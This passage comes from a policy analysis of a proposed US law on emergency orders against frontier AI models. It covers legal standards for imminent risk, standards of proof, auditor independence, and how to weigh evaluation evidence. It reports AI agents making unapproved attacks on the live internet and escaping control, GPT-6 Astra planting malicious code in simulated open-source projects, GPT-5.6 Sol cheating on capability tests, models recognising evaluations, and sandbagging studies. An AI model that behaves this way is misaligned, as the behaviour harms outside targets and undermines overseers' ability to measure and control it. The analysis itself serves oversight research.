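The Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). KFC Western had found petroleum in the soil at its Los Angeles restaurant and spent $211,000 removing it on the county's orders. Three years later, it sued the land's former owners, the Meghrigs, to recover the money. The Court ruled against KFC Western because the law does not cover waste that no longer presents a danger. It held that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately, but endorsed a lower court's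 view that the threat must exist now even though its effects may come later.

Lower courts have used that distinction to allow action well before anyone falls ill. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), which concerned mercury that a chemical plant had released into the Penobscot River, a federal appeals court held that a reasonable prospect of serious harm from a near-term threat was enough, even without proof that the mercury had already harmed anyone. Some trial courts, however, have rejected claims about contaminated groundwater that nobody was likely to drink, so a hazard may not count as imminent if people are unlikely to be exposed to it.

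These cases support reading "present" fairly broadly, with two reservations. First, the waste law covers waste that "may present" an endangerment, while the Secretary would have to find that a model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk. This difference may be small, since a risk is already only a possibility. Second, and more importantly, suspending a model could cut off millions of customers, whereas nobody benefits from mercury in a river, and the order in the Maine case only made the company pay for a scientific study. The waste cases are therefore a better precedent for a limited order, such as one requiring a new safeguard, than for a complete shutdown.

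### Five test cases

The table applies the four elements to five situations. The last column gives the likely result under the July text.

| Case | Severity | Probability | Time until harm | Ordinary correction too late? | Imminent catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, while under way | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| Released model with failed weapons safeguards | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Met, unless the developer acts at once | Probably, on the broad reading |
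| Stolen model weights | Depends on the model | Disputed | Disputed | Met, but an order may also be too late | Possibly, but perhaps beyond the Secretary's power |
| Dangerous capability in internal use | Met | Disputed | Missing without a route to victims | Usually missing | Depends on containment |
| Rapid automation of AI research | Disputed | Disputed | Missing | Disputed | Probably not |

The agents' conduct in the Hugging Face incident easily fits the July bill's list. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and escaped their developer's control. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) compared their actions to "a string of white-collar felonies", which is close to the bill's test of whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it. The attack began in an evaluation, but that would not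 matter because the definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for testing.

Severity would be difficult to show because the published accounts describe a break-in, not mass injuries or a billion dollars of damage. An auditor could argue that agents inside a company that distributes software and models to many others might have caused much more harm, but would have to show that this was a material risk and not just a conceivable one. The threat was immediate during the attack, but *Meghrig* suggests that once OpenAI had contained the agents on 20 July, the past attack alone would not be enough, and an auditor would need to show a continuing risk of repetition. The escape in September suggests that such a risk existed. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for language on containing models. A containment rule may suit this case better than an emergency trigger,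 because it can apply to an escape that hurts nobody.

Suppose someone publishes a way to bypass a released model's safeguards and get detailed help with a biological weapon. The possible harm is clearly severe enough, provided the help is not already publicly available. The probability depends on a chain of events. If 1,000 people obtain the instructions, one in 1,000 seriously tries to build a weapon and one attempt in 20 succeeds, the chance of an attack is about 5 per cent. If only one person in 100,000 tries, the chance falls to 0.05 per cent.

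Each day the weakness stays open, more people can copy the instructions, and a later fix will not remove their copies. This resembles a present threat whose effects come later, even though an attack might take months to prepare and there may be no known attacker. It is the strongest of the five cases for the broad reading. Ordinary correction could be far too slow, since up to 28 days could pass before the Under Secretary receives the developer's formal response to a problem that an IVO discovers between regular reports. But if the developer closes the weakness within hours, an emergency order would add little.

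Theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident under the July text even if no harm follows. Whether the theft is also an imminent catastrophic risk depends on what the model can do and who has it. A thief can remove many safeguards by retraining the model, but a foreign government that wants to copy the technology poses a different danger from a group that wants to build a weapon.

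The bill's wording might also require an auditor to refer a danger that the Secretary has no clear power to address. Under the bill, catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's *storage* of a model, which would cover badly protected weights, but the Secretary can issue orders only on development, deployment and internal use. After a theft, the danger comes mainly from the thief. The case for an order is stronger if the same security hole remains open while the developer trains a more capable model.

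**A dangerous capability in internal use.** The ability to design a dangerous pathogen does not by itself make a model a threat to the public, just as contaminated groundwater may harm nobody if nobody drinks it. If a few dozen vetted employees use the model on an isolated network, the developer can usually correct problems before they reach anyone. Theft, a malicious employee or the model's own actions could still expose people to harm. A model that works as an agent with internet access can already reach victims fairly directly, as the July attack showed.

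An auditor should therefore examine containment as closely as capability. The benefit test may be hard to apply here, because the public gets little from a model it cannot use. The developer could reply that the model is speeding up research whose benefits will come later, and the definition does not specify how far ahead an auditor should look.

**Rapid automation of AI research.** Suppose a developer's models begin designing their successors with little human involvement, and each generation arrives faster than the last. Some people fear that this could end in a loss of control far worse than anything else on this list. But building a better model is not itself a cyberattack, a crime or help with a weapon, and if managers choose to delegate the work, the models have not evaded their control. Even under the broad reading of "present", an auditor would have to identify a foreseeable and material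 risk that the process would lead to one of the listed acts. The probability and timing of that are very uncertain.

The argument for urgency is that ordinary oversight may fall behind. If a new generation appeared every six weeks, four could arrive between an IVO's six-monthly reports, although the IVO could choose to report more often. Lau and colleagues describe disclosure and audit requirements planned for the reworked bill, which seem a better starting point than calling the research imminently dangerous. Congress could also set a more concrete trigger, such as a developer's inability to test each new model before using it to build the next.

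## How much evidence a finding needs

An auditor who suspects an imminent danger will rarely be sure of it. A law therefore has to specify how strong the evidence must be before an auditor signs a finding or officials restrict a model, and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. In June 2026, for example, an experienced evaluator's results for one model differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how the evaluator treated the model's cheating.

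### Standards of proof

American law has several standards of proof. The lowest is reason to suspect. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police can briefly stop someone if they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime, but not on a hunch. Reasonable belief requires more evidence, roughly the "probable cause" that police need for an arrest, though the claim does not have to be more likely than not. Most civil lawsuits use a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence has to make the claim highly probable. Courts avoid giving these standards numbers, but judges surveyed have often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75 per cent.

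An unexplained gap in a model's activity logs might give an auditor reason to suspect that the model had escaped its test environment. Traffic from the environment to an outside server during the gap would support a reasonable belief that it had. If the server's owner had recorded a break-in at the same hour, an escape would be more likely than not. A backup copy of the model's commands could make the case clear and convincing.

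A law has to specify both how large a risk must be and how sure the auditor must be of it. An auditor could have clear and convincing evidence that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a mass killing, or only a suspicion that the chance is 1 in 2. The July bill's definition of imminent catastrophic risk specifies neither. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO must refer a model once it "determines" that the model poses such a risk, so one auditor might refer a model on a suspicion while another waited for near-certainty. When Congress names no standard of proof, the default in a formal agency hearing is a preponderance of the evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). That default would not apply to an auditor's finding, which is not a hearing.

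### Short and long restrictions

The law accepts weaker evidence for some short restrictions than for indefinite ones. In California, police who have probable cause to believe a person is dangerous because of a mental disorder can detain them for up to 72 hours. To commit someone indefinitely, a state needs clear and convincing evidence, the Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). The Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to provide it. The same reasoning applies to AI audits, since a standard that no available test could meet would prevent all emergency orders.

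A short restriction costs less than a long one but also prevents less harm, so its lower cost alone doesn't justify a lower standard of evidence. Suppose that suspending a model costs $10 million a day and that the model, if dangerous, does expected harm of $100 million a day. Suspension is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10 per cent, whether it lasts one day or 90.

Auditors can gather more evidence during a suspension by rerunning tests, searching logs and interviewing staff. A law can therefore let officials act on a reasonable belief in the first week but require much more evidence by the fourth. Some costs also grow faster than the length of the suspension. Customers might wait a week for a model to return but move to a competitor after three months.

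On the other hand, officials who can renew a short order may keep extending it, because once they have publicly called a model dangerous, they have a reason to keep concluding that it is. Even a one-week order can do lasting damage if it coincides with a launch. A low standard of evidence also produces more false alarms, which would give developers another reason to withhold information from auditors.

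These objections mostly support strict time limits. A sensible scheme might let officials impose a provisional order for up to two weeks on a reasonable belief, but require a preponderance of the evidence for anything longer and fresh evidence at each renewal. Given the state of the tests, a standard of clear and convincing evidence seems too demanding even for a 90-day order, though it might suit a permanent ban.

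### Making the developer prove safety

A different approach is to require the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that each safety case covers one particular setting for training or use, so a safety case for a chatbot would not cover the same model working as an agent inside the company. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, that its safeguards would block one, or that its monitoring would catch one in time, and would need evidence for whichever argument it used. In November 2024 AISI published a template for the "inability" argument, that a model lacks the skill to do harm.

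The developer has the model, the records and most of the money, so it can usually resolve a doubt more easily than anyone else. If doubts counted against the developer, as they do when release requires approval, it would have a reason to resolve them.

But nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every situation. Developers would write their safety cases to persuade, and a well-written case can hide a weak test. As models become more capable, developers also lose the argument that is simplest to check, which is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. They then have to rely on safeguards and monitoring, which may fail in ways nobody has tested.

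The burden of proof could shift from officials to the developer during the emergency. Officials would have to justify the first order, since a developer can't assemble a serious safety case in three days. To get a longer order lifted, the developer would have to present a safety case. The law would then need to set a deadline for officials to identify a specific flaw in it, and the order would lapse if they found none. Otherwise officials could keep a model offline indefinitely, because no safety case is perfect.

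### What each kind of evidence can prove

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

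Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of skill. If the true success rate on that network were below 78 per cent, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. But the result is much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the simulation was also small and had no cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

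Failures in a capability test are harder to interpret than successes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security lab Irregular, reports large gains on the lab's easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on its "Elite" ones. That might reflect a real limit, or the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Auditors also have limited time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, more than half of the 72 hours that the July bill allows for a referral.

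Simulations can also show how a model chooses to behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part. When a model refuses, the auditor doesn't learn what it would have done if it had accepted the work.

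Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections. A single bypass proves that the protections can be beaten, but it does little to single out a dangerous model, because AISI's testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The effort required is more informative. Between two generations of models, the time testers needed to find a general-purpose bypass rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. An auditor should report how long a bypass took, how much skill it required and what help the model then gave.

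Real incidents prove that a behaviour can occur outside a simulation. AISI had one in July 2026. In 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, agents took unapproved action on the live internet 19 times, in some cases against real people, according to a technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The attacks failed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but that researchers traced them all to a few connected behaviours. An auditor who counted them as 19 independent warnings would greatly overstate the evidence.

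The cause of an incident can also be unclear. AISI acknowledged that its test design had contributed to this one. According to OpenAI, the institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off Sol's cyber classifiers (separate systems that block dangerous cyber activity). The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. Nobody knows to what extent Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people.

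Internal records show how a model behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol when OpenAI simulated its own coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the counts over 54,218 tasks as 34 for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). AISI's evaluation in September suggested that Astra was the less safe model, but an auditor who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the opposite.

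Both results could be right. Ordinary coding tasks usually give a model a legitimate way to succeed, whereas AISI designed its scenarios to offer none. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong suspects a more worrying explanation, that OpenAI had trained away particular bad behaviours without fixing their underlying cause. Less serious misbehaviour was about as common in Astra as in Sol. The figures fit the critic's explanation but do not establish it.

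### How tests go wrong

Models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

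The measurement is sensitive to method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and which AI model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements of them. Li and colleagues also asked about the test directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working.

Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If it suspected every test and never suspected one in real use, testing would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But suspicion may not have caused the difference,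 because the more obvious tests might also have been easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

An auditor can't correct for a model's ability to recognize tests with a single adjustment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test recognition in openly available models and found that the results were barely correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Declining was honest, but it would give officials no finding to act on.

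Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as well. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading models' reasoning.

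A more serious possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it. One team trained five models, two of which would do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but were given odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

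With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the investigators got two of the five right. Training helped because a single correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The experiment was a hard test because people had trained the models to deceive the investigators, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. It still suggests that an auditor should be allowed to train a copy of the model before relying on a reassuring capability test.

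Weak prompting causes a similar error without any deception. A test measures only what the evaluator draws out of a model, and AISI has found that measured capability changes when evaluators let agents use more computing power. A short audit on a small budget may therefore miss a danger that a determined attacker would find.

An unrealistic test can overstate or understate what an attacker could do with a model, and the overall error in Zero Energy could be in either direction. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to work their way towards, and there were no security staff to evade. Both made the task easier. But the models also worked without human help, and AISI did not measure how much a skilled attacker could add.

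### The Astra evaluation

AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra tested whether the model would attack outsiders to finish a task. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe how they arrived at attack rates of 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. In each scenario, the model under test had to break into a specific computer as a security exercise. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. The internet was not on the list, but it seemed to be reachable. Most scenarios began with notes summarising the model's earlier attempts, all of which had failed. In one, the notes recorded 2,143 failed variations on a digital signature and about 310,000 requests in search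 of hidden pages. Another AI model simulated the computers and people the tested model encountered, so nothing real was at risk.

In a typical successful attack, Astra noticed that the target used software resembling a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer, wrote malicious code, created a fake account and submitted the code under a misleading description. Many runs ended earlier because the model could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no attacks, though it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. AISI ran all the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers off and thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

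In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions reduced this to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on an ambiguity that an operator could easily remove. But four attacks after an explicit prohibition are still a serious failure to follow instructions.

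In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The two older models never asked for permission. A real supervisor might have said no, so the simulation could overstate what Astra would do under close supervision. It better reflects how Astra would behave if left to run by itself overnight.

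Astra may also have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real. It often spotted mistakes in the simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason for going ahead. But it also claimed mistakes that were not there. For example, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character code. In some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the belief caused the attacks or was only an excuse. In an earlier version of the simulation, Astra misbehaved in up to 12 per cent of runs, according to the LessWrong critic. AISI then tried to make the simulation more convincing, and the rate rose. The scenarios may also have changed, so this does not show that realism made the attacks more frequent.

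The figure of 29.2 per cent is the rate of attacks per run, not the probability that Astra is dangerous, so a figure below 50 per cent doesn't mean the evidence falls short of a preponderance. If each run had the same independent chance of an attack, ten runs would produce at least one attack about 97 per cent of the time. At the lower rate of 4 in 49, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be about 57 per cent.

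The evaluation clearly shows that Astra, without its classifiers, sometimes breaks the rules of these simulated exercises. Together with the real incidents in July, it supports a reasonable belief that Astra could do the same on a real network. That belief would justify a short, narrow order requiring OpenAI to keep the classifiers on, or to cut off internet access, when it uses Astra for cyber work. It would not justify withdrawing the public version, which AISI did not test with its safeguards working. The evidence also does not establish an imminent catastrophic risk as the July bill defines it, because nobody showed that an attack would probably do harm on that scale.

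### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a capability measurement can fail even when the developer cooperates. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take a person from minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

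Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. It hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests that would grade them, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
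| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well Sol works within the rules, but may understate its skill, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures whether Sol can get the required result by any means, which an attacker might care about, but a trick that works on a test may be useless elsewhere. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three numbers robust.

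Suppose a law allowed an emergency order for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would exceed that threshold under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's usual one, although its behaviour was the same in each case. The three estimates would therefore justify requiring a new test with the loopholes closed, and perhaps a limited finding about the cheating, which METR observed directly. They would not justify an emergency order based on capability or a conclusion that the model is safe.

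METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of comparable models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI progress. This seems reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's figures. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had shared them. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since the model might have learned to hide them. Outsiders could not rule that out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

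Sol's cheating was not unusual. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An auditor should therefore choose a scoring rule before seeing the results, and also report the results under the alternative rules.

### Combining test results

If danger is rare, even a good test can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2 per cent of frontier models present a particular danger, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true error rates of the tests in this section.) Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 safe models. Only 16 of the 65 flagged models, or 24.6 per cent, would be dangerous.

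That might be enough for reason to suspect, and perhaps for a reasonable belief, but it is well short of a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose the auditor gives the 65 flagged models a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it. On average, it would flag 12.8 of the 16 dangerous models and 2.45 of the 49 safe ones. A model flagged twice would have an 83.9 per cent probability of being dangerous (12.8 divided by 15.25), which many judges would consider clear and convincing.

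A second positive result adds much evidence only if the two tests make errors independently. If both tests used the same unrealistic simulation, and half of the safe models that failed the first test failed the second for the same reason, the second test would flag 24.5 safe models instead of 2.45. The probability of danger after two positive results would then be only 34.3 per cent, and the auditor would know little more than after the first test.

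AISI's July incident and its September evaluation of Astra are only partly independent evidence. The researchers modelled the evaluation's scenarios on the incident and similar ones. Both involved cyber exercises with classifiers off, and in both the agents worked from summaries of their earlier attempts. The two still support each other, because the incident involved real people and the evaluation tested a newer model, but they provide less support than two fully independent findings would. A review of how employees use Astra with its safeguards on would add more than another simulation of the same kind.

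The starting probability matters just as much. If the auditor had tested a model because an employee reported something strange, 20 per cent might be a better starting point than 2 per cent. A single positive result would raise the probability of danger to 80 per cent. Auditors and developers will often disagree about the starting probability, so auditors should include it in the finding.

A pass is also less reassuring if models can recognise tests. With the original test, a model that passed would have a 0.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models could often tell that they were being tested, and the detection rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, that chance would rise to 1.3 per cent. A pass would then give officials very little new information.

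### What a usable finding contains

An official who receives a finding may have only hours to decide what to stop and how confident to be. The table lists what a finding should contain, using as an example an imagined finding about Astra based on the September evidence.

| Part | What the auditor should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm, the model version and the setting | Unapproved attacks by GPT-6 Astra during internal cyber work with classifiers off |
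| Causal path | Each step from the model to the victims | The agent gets stuck, reaches the internet, creates a fake account and plants malicious code that others install |
| Tests | Design, settings, number of runs and all results, including favourable ones | 29.2 per cent of runs; 4 of 49 with clearer instructions; fewer serious flags than Sol in ordinary coding |
| Uncertainty | The starting probability, likely errors and the standard of proof met | Reasonable belief that attacks could occur on a real network; damage on a catastrophic scale not shown |
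| Dissent | Disagreements within the audit team, and the developer's reply | One auditor thinks Astra attacked because it recognised a simulation |
| Missing access | What the auditor needed but did not get | Records of internal use; tests with classifiers on |
| Reversal | Results that would lead the auditor to withdraw the finding | No attacks in 300 varied runs with classifiers on |

The last row needs a number because "further testing" could otherwise go on indefinitely. If the auditor saw no attacks in 300 independent runs, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true attack rate was below 1 per cent in those conditions. Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the auditor would need many different scenarios. Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how much damage one attack could do.

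Some existing reports come close to this format. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named two threats (automated AI research and a model copying itself without permission) and estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. It also stated that its low-risk judgement assumed no major changes in the model's design or training incentives.

Findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For Astra, a new version of the model or a change to its classifiers might be enough to make a conclusion lapse. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance to show how far an auditor relied on the company's own information. Auditors can't yet reach the top two levels, which would be needed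 to rule out serious deception by the company, so officials should treat any current finding of safety with some caution.

Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In an emergency, a company might have a few hours to point out, for example, that the auditor had tested the wrong version of the model. Officials also need enough detail to check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the president's June order for letting the NSA director both set the classified criteria for covered models and decide which models meet them, because no outside expert could then catch a mistake. Part of a finding may have to stay secret, especially if it describes a weapon or an unpatched security hole, but at least one qualified person outside the audit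 team should see the whole finding.

A complete finding would often take longer than 72 hours, but the auditor could immediately report the threat, the causal path and the known gaps, then add the remaining test results within days. A two-page referral based on a single simulation, and clearly labelled as such, would be more useful to officials than a polished report that arrives after the agents have escaped again.

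## Who qualifies as an independent auditor

Officials who receive an urgent finding will rarely have time to repeat the auditor's tests, so a law has to specify in advance whose findings they can trust. Nearly everyone agrees that the auditor should be independent, but they define independence differently. An auditor might own no shares in a developer and still depend entirely on it for records and future contracts.

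### Tests of independence and competence

An auditor's independence is easier to judge by several separate tests than as a single quality. The most obvious test is who selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor. The power to dismiss matters most in an emergency, because a developer could use it in the days between when the auditor first suspects a problem and when it signs a finding.

Financial ties can compromise an auditor even if nobody interferes with its work. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also made audit team members wait a year before becoming a client's chief financial officer, since people who hope to work for a company may go easy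 on it.

A developer can also steer an audit by controlling its scope and methods, for example by excluding unreleased models. Access is a separate matter, because an auditor may be free to ask any question but still not get the records needed to answer it. An auditor who finds a danger must be free to report it without the developer's permission and without giving the developer time to edit the report.

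Independent auditors also need technical competence and information security. An auditor who cannot interpret a model's activity logs is no use. Weak security may be dangerous because auditors collect descriptions of unpatched security holes and ways around weapons safeguards, which might be easier to steal from them than from the developer.

These requirements can conflict with independence. Many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model learned to do it at a developer, and strict security rules give developers a defensible reason to withhold things from auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and impose cooling-off periods on people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors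 that make them less dependent on their clients. Several contributors work for likely auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits becoming widespread, though these rules would constrain their employers.

### The annual compliance auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

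The bill does not define "financial interest". Since it expressly allows fees, a firm that gets 80 per cent of its income from one developer would probably qualify, even though losing that client could ruin it. The ban on results-based payment also does not cover the prospect of another contract. If an audit pays $5 million a year and a harsh report would cut the auditor's chance of renewal from 90 to 40 per cent, the report would cost the auditor an expected $2.5 million of next year's income.

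The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm managed those conflicts. This disclosure may embarrass a badly conflicted firm, but it comes after the developer has chosen its auditor. Officials also cannot revoke an auditor's licence, because auditors do not need one.

Even a fully independent compliance auditor should not trigger an emergency order, because it checks only whether a developer has followed a safety framework. A developer can comply fully with a framework that overlooks the danger, and some breaches harm nobody.

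### Licensed auditors in the July bill

An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would also have to write conflict-of-interest rules, including requirements for reports on an IVO's funding sources and self-audits of its personnel and leaders.

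The IVO would have considerable freedom to report its findings. It would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer would have no chance to soften it. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the assessments and any emergency referral, so a single federal official could not easily suppress a warning. The IVO would choose its own methods, within its approved plan and the regulations, and its work would have to cover the developer's internal use of models.

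The statute has surprisingly few rules on auditors' selection and financial ties. Its explicit bans on cross-ownership and results-based payment appear in the section on annual compliance audits but not in the IVO section. The Under Secretary's rules would presumably fill the gap, but a later Under Secretary could weaken them without asking Congress. Writing the same two bans into the IVO section would be safer.

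"Independence from the artificial intelligence industry" is also hard to apply. It presumably means freedom from the industry's ownership and influence, because a literal reading would exclude any organisation whose clients are all AI companies, including most of the likely IVOs. Even so, officials could reasonably disagree about whether a nonprofit is independent if its largest donor holds shares in Anthropic, or whether an accounting firm is independent if it advises a developer's parent company on tax.

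The bill requires a very large developer to retain an IVO but has no rule on dismissing one. Nothing in the auditor provisions would stop the developer from replacing an IVO that asked difficult questions. Listed companies in the US already have to disclose promptly when their financial auditor leaves and whether the two had disagreed. Congress could require similar notice to the Under Secretary and let a departing IVO finish any inquiry into an imminent danger.

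The licensing test may also be impossible to meet as written. The Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An auditor can recommend fixes but cannot make a developer carry them out, so no audit plan can ensure that a model is safe. Officials would probably interpret the test generously, but a developer or a rival auditor might challenge a licence on this ground.

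The statute leaves information security largely to regulations. It requires the Under Secretary to create a secure way to submit reports and lets a developer impose reasonable security protocols, but it sets no minimum standard for an IVO's own systems. Without such a standard, each developer would set its own requirements, and some would use them to slow the auditor down.

The bill tests auditors' independence from the industry but not from politicians. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who can license auditors and revoke their licences, including when new technology has made their methods obsolete. Because the field changes so quickly, officials could claim this about almost any auditor. An administration that disliked an auditor's warnings might therefore find a lawful-looking reason to remove it. Expert panels could advise on revocation but not prevent it, and a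 court might take months to reverse it.

### Immunity from suit

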